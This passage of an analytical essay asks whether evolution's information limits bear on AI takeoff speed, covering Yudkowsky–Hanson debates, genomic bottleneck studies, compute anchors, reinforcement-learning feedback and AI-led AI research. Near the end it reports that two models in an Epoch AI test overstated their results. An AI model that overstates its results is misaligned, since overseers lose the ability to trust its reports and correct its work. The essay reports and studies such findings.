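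It may not show even that, because selection on the brain may not have been steady. Selection could have grown much stronger as intelligence came to matter more, and the large gain in ability would then have come from a large amount of selection. The one-bit limit would support Yudkowsky's argument here. If the whole genome can gain only one bit per generation and the brain normally gets a tenth of that, as Worden assumed, then devoting all selection to the brain would speed up its evolution only tenfold. Hledík and colleagues' bound allows a far larger increase. So this inference can still be made without the one-bit limit, but it has less support, because the genetic change need not have been small.

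Yudkowsky considers a thousandfold increase in selection on the brain and gives two replies that don't use the limit. The first is that a complex new organ requires too many sequential steps for evolution to have built one in the time available. The second is that a mutation with a tiny advantage usually dies out, so the mutations that spread must have brought real benefits. This reply is weaker, because selection can make a large difference by slightly changing the frequencies of thousands of existing alleles, none of which has to spread from a single copy. He also concedes that gains in fitness may overstate gains in intelligence, since a small mental advantage can bring a large reproductive one if everyone wants to mate with whoever seems slightly cleverer.

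The larger weakness is that no scale exists for comparing the intelligence gained in different periods. Yudkowsky admits that he is partly judging by eye, from brain sizes, tools, campfires and the shape of the throat. This evidence counts against a drastic slowdown, but it might not show a modest one.

### Hanson's case for accumulated knowledge

Hanson thought that most advances in ability come from many small innovations accumulating across a large community, and less from a few big insights. His main example was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who planned in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team showed an audience the computer mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing, decades before most people used them. But the team never became extraordinarily productive, even at improving its own tools, and it broke up after losing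 most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson doubted that visiting the future to see modern software would have made much difference, because useful tools also need thousands of minor insights that builders and users work out over time.

He expected the same of AI. In his scenario for computer emulations of human brains, a few key insights bring large cost savings at first, but most later gains come from many small improvements.

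Hanson also pointed out that farming and industry had sped up economic growth about as much as the arrival of humans had. He thought farming began once people had learned enough about plants and animals to live in one place, and industry began once networks of specialists had formed. Neither needed a new kind of brain, so a great leap in what people can do is weak evidence that better brain design brings great returns. Yudkowsky replied that farming mattered because it led to writing and to people who could spend their lives on one subject.

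Hanson attributed humans' enormous lead over chimpanzees to the fact that useful genes can't spread from one species to another, so chimpanzees had no way to copy the changes in human brains. People do copy each other, and the first farmers and the first industrial nations had much smaller leads. If AI developers can also copy each other, one project is unlikely to leave the rest of the world behind, even if only a tiny change separated humans from chimpanzees. Yudkowsky answered that AI would advance through better mental machinery, and that people can't install an improved cortex the way they can pick up a computer mouse.

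By 2013 Yudkowsky was treating culture as a serious objection. Humans outnumber chimpanzees and communicate far better, so some of the difference in their achievements must come from sharing knowledge. If the large gain came from starting to accumulate knowledge at all, it may happen only once. Going from no sharing to a little might matter far more than going from a little to nearly perfect sharing.

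He answered that chimpanzees with a device that passed skills directly between their brains would probably still never understand linear algebra. He also argued that the printing press brought large new gains long after speech and writing, which is odd if only crossing a single threshold mattered, and that AIs could copy themselves and transfer whole skills, which people have never been able to do. These answers show that further gains are possible, but not how large they would be.

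Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* gives numbers for the cultural explanation. If a brain adjusts itself only twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one small change to the genome. Without culture, nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies. A small genetic change that let people pass on some of this learning could therefore have had an enormous effect.

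The dispute about culture doesn't depend on the one-bit limit. Hanson and Yudkowsky could agree that very little genetic information separates humans from chimpanzees and still disagree about whether the difference made humans think better or let them keep what earlier people had learned.

### Planets where intelligence never evolved

People can observe the evolution of intelligence only on a planet where it happened. This is a problem for the common argument that AI must be feasible because blind natural selection has already produced intelligence. The crudest version, which *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* lists among proposed routes to AI, is to gather enough computing power to imitate evolution. Even if intelligence evolved on only one planet in a trillion trillion, everyone who wondered how hard it was to evolve would live on one of those planets and see that evolution had succeeded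 there.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom analysed this problem in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). Yudkowsky explains their main result with lockpickers who have five hours to open five locks. One lock takes ten hours on average and another takes a hundred. The few who succeed spend about as long on the hundred-hour lock as on the ten-hour lock, because anyone who spends longer runs out of time. They therefore can't tell from their times which lock was harder.

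Similarly, if intelligence requires several very unlikely steps, those steps should be spread fairly evenly across the history of a planet where it evolves, however unlikely each one was. The origin of life and the first complex cells could be steps of this kind. The step from ape to human probably isn't, because it happened too fast. If five such steps occurred at random times in Earth's 4.5 billion years, the chance that a given one took less than 6 million years would be about 0.7 per cent. The chance that it took less than 50 million years, Yudkowsky's figure for the time since human ancestors were about as intelligent as mice, would be about 5 per cent.

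The selection effect therefore weakens the claim that evolution found intelligence easily, but mostly for the long period before mammals. It barely weakens the claim that the last step was easy once apes existed. Yudkowsky adds that a step that is unlikely for evolution may be simple for an engineer, as inventing the wheel was. All these conclusions are based on how long the steps took, so they don't depend on a limit on bits per generation.

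### Goetz's argument for a larger explosion

In *Information theory and FOOM*, Phil Goetz used information theory to predict an even greater intelligence explosion than Yudkowsky did. When a reader suggested that the one-bit limit supported this argument, Goetz replied that the limit was a mistake, citing counts of protein domains, the modules that make up proteins.

About 64 per cent of known domains already existed some 2 billion years ago, before organisms whose cells have a nucleus split from bacteria. Goetz concluded that evolution had produced most of its information early and had slowed down since. Because intelligence had risen faster and faster, he argued, each new piece of genetic information must have produced more intelligence than the one before. He wrote that 51 per cent of the information in human DNA would be enough to build a bacterium at best, while 95 to 99 per cent would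 be enough to build a chimpanzee.

In science, by contrast, each addition to people's information seemed to yield less new knowledge. The numbers of scientists and papers had doubled every 10 to 15 years, but Goetz estimated that important discoveries had doubled only every 50 to 100 years between 1600 and 1940. If knowledge could grow out of information as intelligence grew out of genes, the facts people already have must imply vastly more than anyone has worked out. An AI that was better at drawing inferences could discover those implications without collecting new data.

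Goetz put this into formulas that he called irresponsible assumptions. He assumed that information grows as the logarithm of time and that intelligence grows exponentially with time, which makes intelligence an exponential of an exponential of information. Raising the information score from 1 to 2 then multiplies intelligence by about 100, and raising it from 2 to 3 multiplies it by more than 300,000. He had not fitted these formulas to data and was confident only that they fitted better than straight lines. He also did not conclude that the explosion would necessarily be sudden, because working out everything that existing knowledge implies might take more computing power than the universe could supply.

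He marked the comparison between getting knowledge from information and getting intelligence from genes as a "Weak point", and everything else depends on it. Genes are instructions for building a brain, while scientific data are material for a brain to think about. Instructions often show increasing returns simply because the parts need each other. A car with half its parts doesn't move, and the last few parts seem to produce all of its speed, but this doesn't mean that a library contains a huge store of undiscovered knowledge.

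Several commenters disputed Goetz's use of a count of domains to measure information. One argued that a genome holds much more information about when and where to make proteins than about the proteins themselves. Goetz answered that regulatory DNA is a small fraction of the DNA that codes for proteins. Later estimates contradict him. Only 1 to 2 per cent of the human genome codes for proteins, while Rands and colleagues estimate that about 8 per cent is functional, so most functional DNA lies outside the coding regions. A count of domains misses most of the changes that selection probably made in the human line, and could show a slowdown that did not happen.

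Another commenter pointed out that the easiest domains to discover are the ones many kinds of organism share, and these are usually the oldest. Genes can also move between distant species, which makes a recent domain look ancient. Both effects would exaggerate how much evolution achieved early on.

Goetz's calculation also depended on when life began. He calculated that bacteria had gained information six times as fast in their first billion years as in the next two billion. When a commenter noted that life began at least 3.7 billion years ago, Goetz conceded that the extra 700 million years might straighten the curve and remove one of his exponentials. With that time added, his figures give an early rate about three and a half times the later one.

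Others doubted that intelligence shows increasing returns at all. One critic cited a study finding that differences in human intelligence come from very many genetic variants with tiny effects, and asked why no small mutations produce great leaps. That evidence concerns differences among living people, so it can't show how intelligence grew over billions of years. But it is hard to reconcile with a formula in which the last small addition of genetic information should have the largest effect.

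## Whether a limit on evolution tells us anything about AI development

An adult human can do many things that no gene encodes, such as reading or solving equations. Natural selection changes only the genome, so a limit on how much information it can add to the genome does not limit what people can know. The limit would apply to AI only if some part of AI development gained information the way a breeding population does.

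### Learning and culture as ways round the limit

*Darwinian demons, evolutionary complexity, and information maximization* (Krakauer, 2011) describes learning as a way for animals to avoid the losses that natural selection involves. When the best of 1,024 equally common types takes over a population, selection yields 10 bits of information, but the other 1,023 types die out. An animal that learns can instead try many behaviours and drop the ones that fail.

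The same equation describes evolution by selection and a standard model of learning by reward. A type becomes more common, or a behaviour more likely, at a rate that depends on how far its fitness or reward exceeds the average. Learning is faster because one animal can make many attempts in a lifetime. But Krakauer argues that learning has its own limit, because learned behaviour can't be more complex than the reward signal behind it.

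That limit is weaker than it sounds. Given the rules of Go, the program AlphaZero learned to play better than any human from the results of games against itself. Its play is not very complex in the mathematical sense, because a short program containing the rules and the learning method could reproduce it, given enough computing time. So a simple reward can lead to very capable behaviour. Animals also learn from everything they see and hear, not only from rewards.

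The brain has far more room for learned information than the genome has for inherited information. In *Brain Efficiency*, Jacob Cannell estimates that each connection between neurons stores about 5 bits. At that rate, 100 trillion connections would store about 60 terabytes, or 80,000 times the genome's capacity.

Culture lets some of what a person learns outlast them. Pope supposes that people pass on only one ten-thousandth of what they learn. He allows a brain 1.2 billion adjustments in each generation, so 120,000 would survive, compared with a single step of evolution. He concludes that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than evolution.

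Pope's estimate compares numbers of steps, not amounts of information. If each surviving adjustment were worth one bit, culture would gain information 120,000 times faster than evolution at one bit per generation, but only 200 times faster than evolution at 600 bits per generation, which Hledík and colleagues' bound allows in their example. Culture would be much faster either way, so Pope's explanation of human success doesn't depend on the one-bit limit.

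### The genomic bottleneck

In *A critique of pure learning*, Zador (2019) argues that animals rely much less on learning than AI researchers tend to assume. A squirrel can jump between trees within months of birth, and spiders hunt from birth. Their genomes must encode these abilities, but a mammal's genome is far too small to list the connections in its brain. A full list for a human brain would take about 600,000 times as much information as the genome can store.

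Zador calls this constraint the genomic bottleneck and thinks it may be useful, because wiring rules that fit in the genome have to be general and so are more likely to work in new situations. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) similarly treats evolution as lossy compression that keeps the regular patterns in ancestral experience and discards the detail.

In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues tested the idea on artificial neural networks. They gave each neuron in a large network a binary label. A much smaller network, which served as the genome, took the labels of two neurons and calculated the strength of the connection between them. They trained the large network briefly on a task, trained the small one to reproduce the resulting connections, and then used the small one to rebuild the large one. For handwritten digits, they repeated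 this cycle 500 times.

| Task | Compression | Correct before further training | Correct after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

A network compressed about 3,500-fold played the video game BeamRider almost as well as a fully trained one. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, a 2026 follow-up, also found much more compressible networks that performed equally well on two other tasks.

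The photograph networks started with higher scores but did not learn faster afterwards. What they had learned sometimes carried over to new tasks. For a network learning to read house numbers, rules from the photographs helped as much as copying every connection did, with 92 times fewer parameters. Rules from handwritten digits slightly slowed a network learning to recognise clothes.

These results show that a short description can specify a capable network, at least for simple tasks, but not how quickly evolution could find such a description. Shuvaev and colleagues trained both networks by gradient descent, which calculates how to adjust every connection to reduce the error. The small network also learned directly from the large one's experience, whereas genes can't record what an animal has learned.

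A press release about the study, reprinted by SciTechDaily, says the human genome achieves "400,000-fold compression". That is misleading, because nobody could recover an adult's memories or vocabulary from DNA. Most of the difference in information between the genome and the finished brain is detail that the genome doesn't specify and that comes from development, chance and experience.

Zador also thought that once AI matched a mouse, human intelligence might be only a small step further, since human brains appear to use no fundamentally new principles. This is close to the last step of the argument from the speed limit. But AI has not developed in that order. In 2019 he wrote that AI was nowhere near a four-year-old in language or reasoning. AI systems now write software and prove theorems, and their developers did not first build an AI that matched a mouse. Even if the step from ape to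 human was small for evolution, AI may never pass through the stage where that step begins.

### What corresponds to evolution

Writers who compare evolution with AI development disagree about which parts match.

| View | Counterpart of evolution | Counterpart of learning in a lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| The analogy Byrnes rejects | Training | What the finished model does when it runs |
| Zador | Training | Also training |
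| Byrnes | Engineers writing the learning code | Training |
| Pope | The tuning done around a training run | Training |

*Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (Byrnes, 2021) sets three conditions for the analogy in the first row. An automated search has to find the AI's algorithm, it has to do most of the design work, and the finished algorithm has to be intelligent without further help from the search. Byrnes expected that human-level AI would not meet all three. Engineers made flying machines by studying flight and testing designs, not by breeding machines over many generations.

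He also argued that automated search suits some problems much better than others. A program that recognises trucks takes little computing power to run and is far too complicated to write by hand, so it makes sense to let a computer search for it. Each test of a learning algorithm can take weeks on a supercomputer, but the algorithm works by fairly simple principles that people can understand. Byrnes wrote that people had invented every well-known learning algorithm.

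A rule for reinforcement learning that Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025 is at least a partial exception. An automated search discovered the rule, which beat the best human-designed rules on a standard set of Atari games. People still designed the search and the networks that used the rule.

Pope agrees with Byrnes that training corresponds to learning in a lifetime, and uses this to argue against a sudden jump like the one culture brought in human history. AI developers put most of their computing power into one large training run and keep the result, so they have no comparable amount of lost learning to recover. They do start again with each new model. But if each model uses ten times as much computing power as the last, all the earlier ones together used only about a ninth as much as the newest, so keeping what they learned would not speed up development very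 much.

AI systems do lose some of what they learn, though. A language model can pick up a new method during a conversation but not retain it afterward. Pooling what millions of copies learn on the job might produce a jump, although nobody knows how large. Pope himself thinks a fast takeoff is possible if AI systems contribute to AI research or gather their own training data, but he argues that we can't infer from human evolution how fast those processes would be.

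Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, uses human evolution to predict a very fast takeoff. The brain's design fits in a small genome and changed little after the split from chimpanzees, yet the same design let people invent farming, science and computers. He infers that a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" exists, that language models lack it, and that somebody will eventually find it. Once a system based on this core does anything impressive, he expects that reaching superintelligence will take only 0 to 30 more person-years of research. He contrasts this with the millions of person-years in AI 2027, a scenario based on language models.

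The genome shows that a fairly short set of instructions can produce a general learner, whether or not evolution is limited in bits per generation. But it isn't evidence for the figure of 0 to 30 person-years, which depends on how engineers would improve a system that nobody has built. The genome also can't show that the core is still undiscovered. The code for training a language model is short too, and some of Byrnes's readers think the cortex does roughly the same kind of thing as a language model.

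Byrnes points to causal inference, the study of how to work out causes from data, as a field where a simple idea stayed hidden for a long time. Researchers were confused about it for decades before Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework. Such examples show that an undiscovered core is possible, but not that one exists.

Researchers still disagree about whether AI needs a new approach. The 2026 Transformer article *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that Yann LeCun does not expect larger language models alone to reach human-level AI. *This is how the Neocortex Learns* (O'Reilly, 2026) proposes an account of the brain's learning algorithm. Testing such an algorithm on a computer would reveal more about Byrnes's claim than counting the genetic changes since the human and chimpanzee lineages split.

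### Using evolution to estimate computing power

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, drafted *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, which estimated how much computation it would take to train AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. One estimate, the evolution anchor, was about 10⁴¹ operations, roughly the computation done by all the nervous systems in human ancestry. Another, the genome anchor, was about 10³³ operations, based on training a network with about as many parameters as the genome has bytes. Cotra gave each a weight of 10 per cent and relied more on estimates based on the size of the brain.

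Neither anchor uses the speed limit. The first is based on how much computation evolution did, and the second on how much information a genome can store. In 2021 Yudkowsky objected that the amount of computation one process uses does not determine how much a completely different process needs. In 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast from about 2050 to about 2040.

Current systems have used far less computing power than either anchor. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year had taken under 10²⁶ operations to train. That is ten million times less than the genome anchor. Cotra's figures assumed the methods of 2020, so adjusting for better algorithms narrows the gap. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, from December 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms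 become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would be equivalent to about 5 × 10³⁰ in 2020, still 200 times less than the genome anchor. It is debatable whether today's AI counts as what Cotra was forecasting, but it has become very capable without repeating evolution's work, partly because it learns from text people have already written.

Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* uses evolution in the opposite way, to argue against a sudden takeoff. He calculates that the brain is within about a factor of 10 of the physical limits on energy use for a machine of its size. He estimates that a 2021 computer chip was within a factor of 10 to 100 of its own limits. If he is right, AI that matches the brain will already have used up most possible hardware improvements, leaving little to drive an explosion.

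A slow search can produce an excellent result if it runs long enough, so evolution could have produced an efficient brain under any of the speed limits. Neurons have had more than 500 million years to improve, while the features that distinguish human brains from ape brains have had only a few million. Cannell's calculation also mostly concerns the brain's components, and is much weaker evidence about whether a different arrangement of them could think better.

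AI developers aren't limited to the brain's energy budget either. A machine that used a thousand times the 10 watts in Cannell's calculations would draw 10 kilowatts, which costs about a dollar an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. It could be very inefficient and still cost less than a human researcher.

### Information per training step

One part of AI training, reinforcement learning, does resemble the counting of survivors. A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text, and every token gives it feedback. Later, in reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and gets a reward at the end of each attempt. If the reward records only success or failure, each attempt gives at most one bit of information, even if the model wrote thousands of tokens.

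John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab used this contrast in *LoRA Without Regret*, published in September 2025. LoRA is a method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. In one experiment, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems. Those 320,000 attempts provided at most 320,000 bits of information, or 40 kilobytes. The smallest version of LoRA had about 3 million parameters, more than enough to hold that information, and it did as well as training the whole model.

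Those 40 kilobytes are close to the 31 that one bit per generation would allow since the human–chimpanzee split. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a reasoning model from January 2025, is a larger example. Its reinforcement learning consisted of about 5.3 million attempts, which supplied at most 670 kilobytes of information, and its score on a difficult mathematics competition rose from about 16 to 71 per cent. A small amount of information can therefore improve performance a great deal. But this worked only because the model had already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, just as the few base changes that enlarge a brain work only because of what is already there.

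Reinforcement learning also uses its bits differently from natural selection. Each update to R1-Zero combined the results of 512 attempts in a single set of parameters, so a limit of one bit per attempt allowed up to 512 bits per update. Developers can raise that total by running more attempts per update. Selection keeps or discards whole animals, whereas gradient descent works out how each parameter affected the attempts.

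One bit is the most that this kind of reward can give per attempt. If a model succeeds only once in a thousand attempts, each attempt gives about a hundredth of a bit on average. Rewards for partial success can give more. *On-Policy Distillation*, published by Thinking Machines in October 2025, describes a method in which a stronger model grades every token that a weaker one writes, so longer attempts provide more feedback.

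Some bits are also more useful than others. Much of the information in text is about the exact wording of particular documents, while the information in a reward is about whether the model solved the problem. So comparing bit counts doesn't show which kind of training contributes more to a model's abilities.

### Evolution guided by language models

Some AI systems use evolutionary search. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, keeps a population of programs. Language models propose changes to them, an automatic test scores the results, and the best programs become the starting point for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. It also sped up part of the software used to train Gemini, the family of models it runs on, cutting Gemini's training time by 1 per cent.

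Natural mutations are random with respect to whether they help, but a language model proposes edits using what it has learned about programming. Suppose a random edit to a program has a one in a million chance of helping, and a model's edit has a one in ten chance. The model has then narrowed the search by a factor of 100,000, or about 17 bits for each useful change, before any selection. A limit on what selection can add therefore doesn't limit this kind of search. Ordinary crossover combines two programs by cutting them at random places, but a model can combine their ideas without doing so.

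Later systems needed fewer tests or modified themselves. ShinkaEvolve, which Sakana AI released in September 2025, found a new best solution to a problem of packing circles into a square after testing only about 150 programs. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, from May 2025, coding agents rewrote their own software and raised their score on a test of real programming problems from 20 to 50 per cent. The agents did not change their underlying language model, so this was only a limited form of recursive self-improvement. All these systems depend on an automatic test of which programs are better, and much scientific work has no such test.

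### AI systems doing AI research

Researchers can now study directly whether AI systems can speed up AI research. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Genetics could never provide such a figure, because no animal took over part of natural selection's work. Anthropic's estimate shows that the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion has at least partly formed.

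The figure doesn't show how much faster the research went. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and people spent as long as before on the rest, progress would be about 35 per cent faster. The estimate also relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and a model can lead a piece of work without having had the idea for it.

In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, which tested whether models could invent something new. Epoch asked two models to devise a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both overstated their results. Two newer models, which already knew of the method, did better but did not fully solve the task.

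This was only one task, and models are improving quickly. But it measured how hard it is for AI systems to improve a learning algorithm, which counting human genetic changes can't measure. Together with Anthropic's estimate, the result suggests that in 2026 AI could do a large share of the work in a research programme and still struggle to produce a new method that would advance it.

Kaplan wrote that better algorithms had contributed most of the recent growth in what models can do, which suggests that faster research would lead to faster progress. He also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because new ideas have to be tested in experiments. We can't use human evolution to separate the effects of algorithms and computing power, because nobody knows how much of the human advantage came from larger brains, better-organised brains or culture.

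In a note added to *Foom & Doom 1* in July 2026, Byrnes argued that language models have needed a long series of improvements because they rely on data and computing power, and that AI modelled on the brain would not need such a series. If he is wrong and each advance still needs large experiments, even very capable AI researchers would spend much of their time waiting for results.
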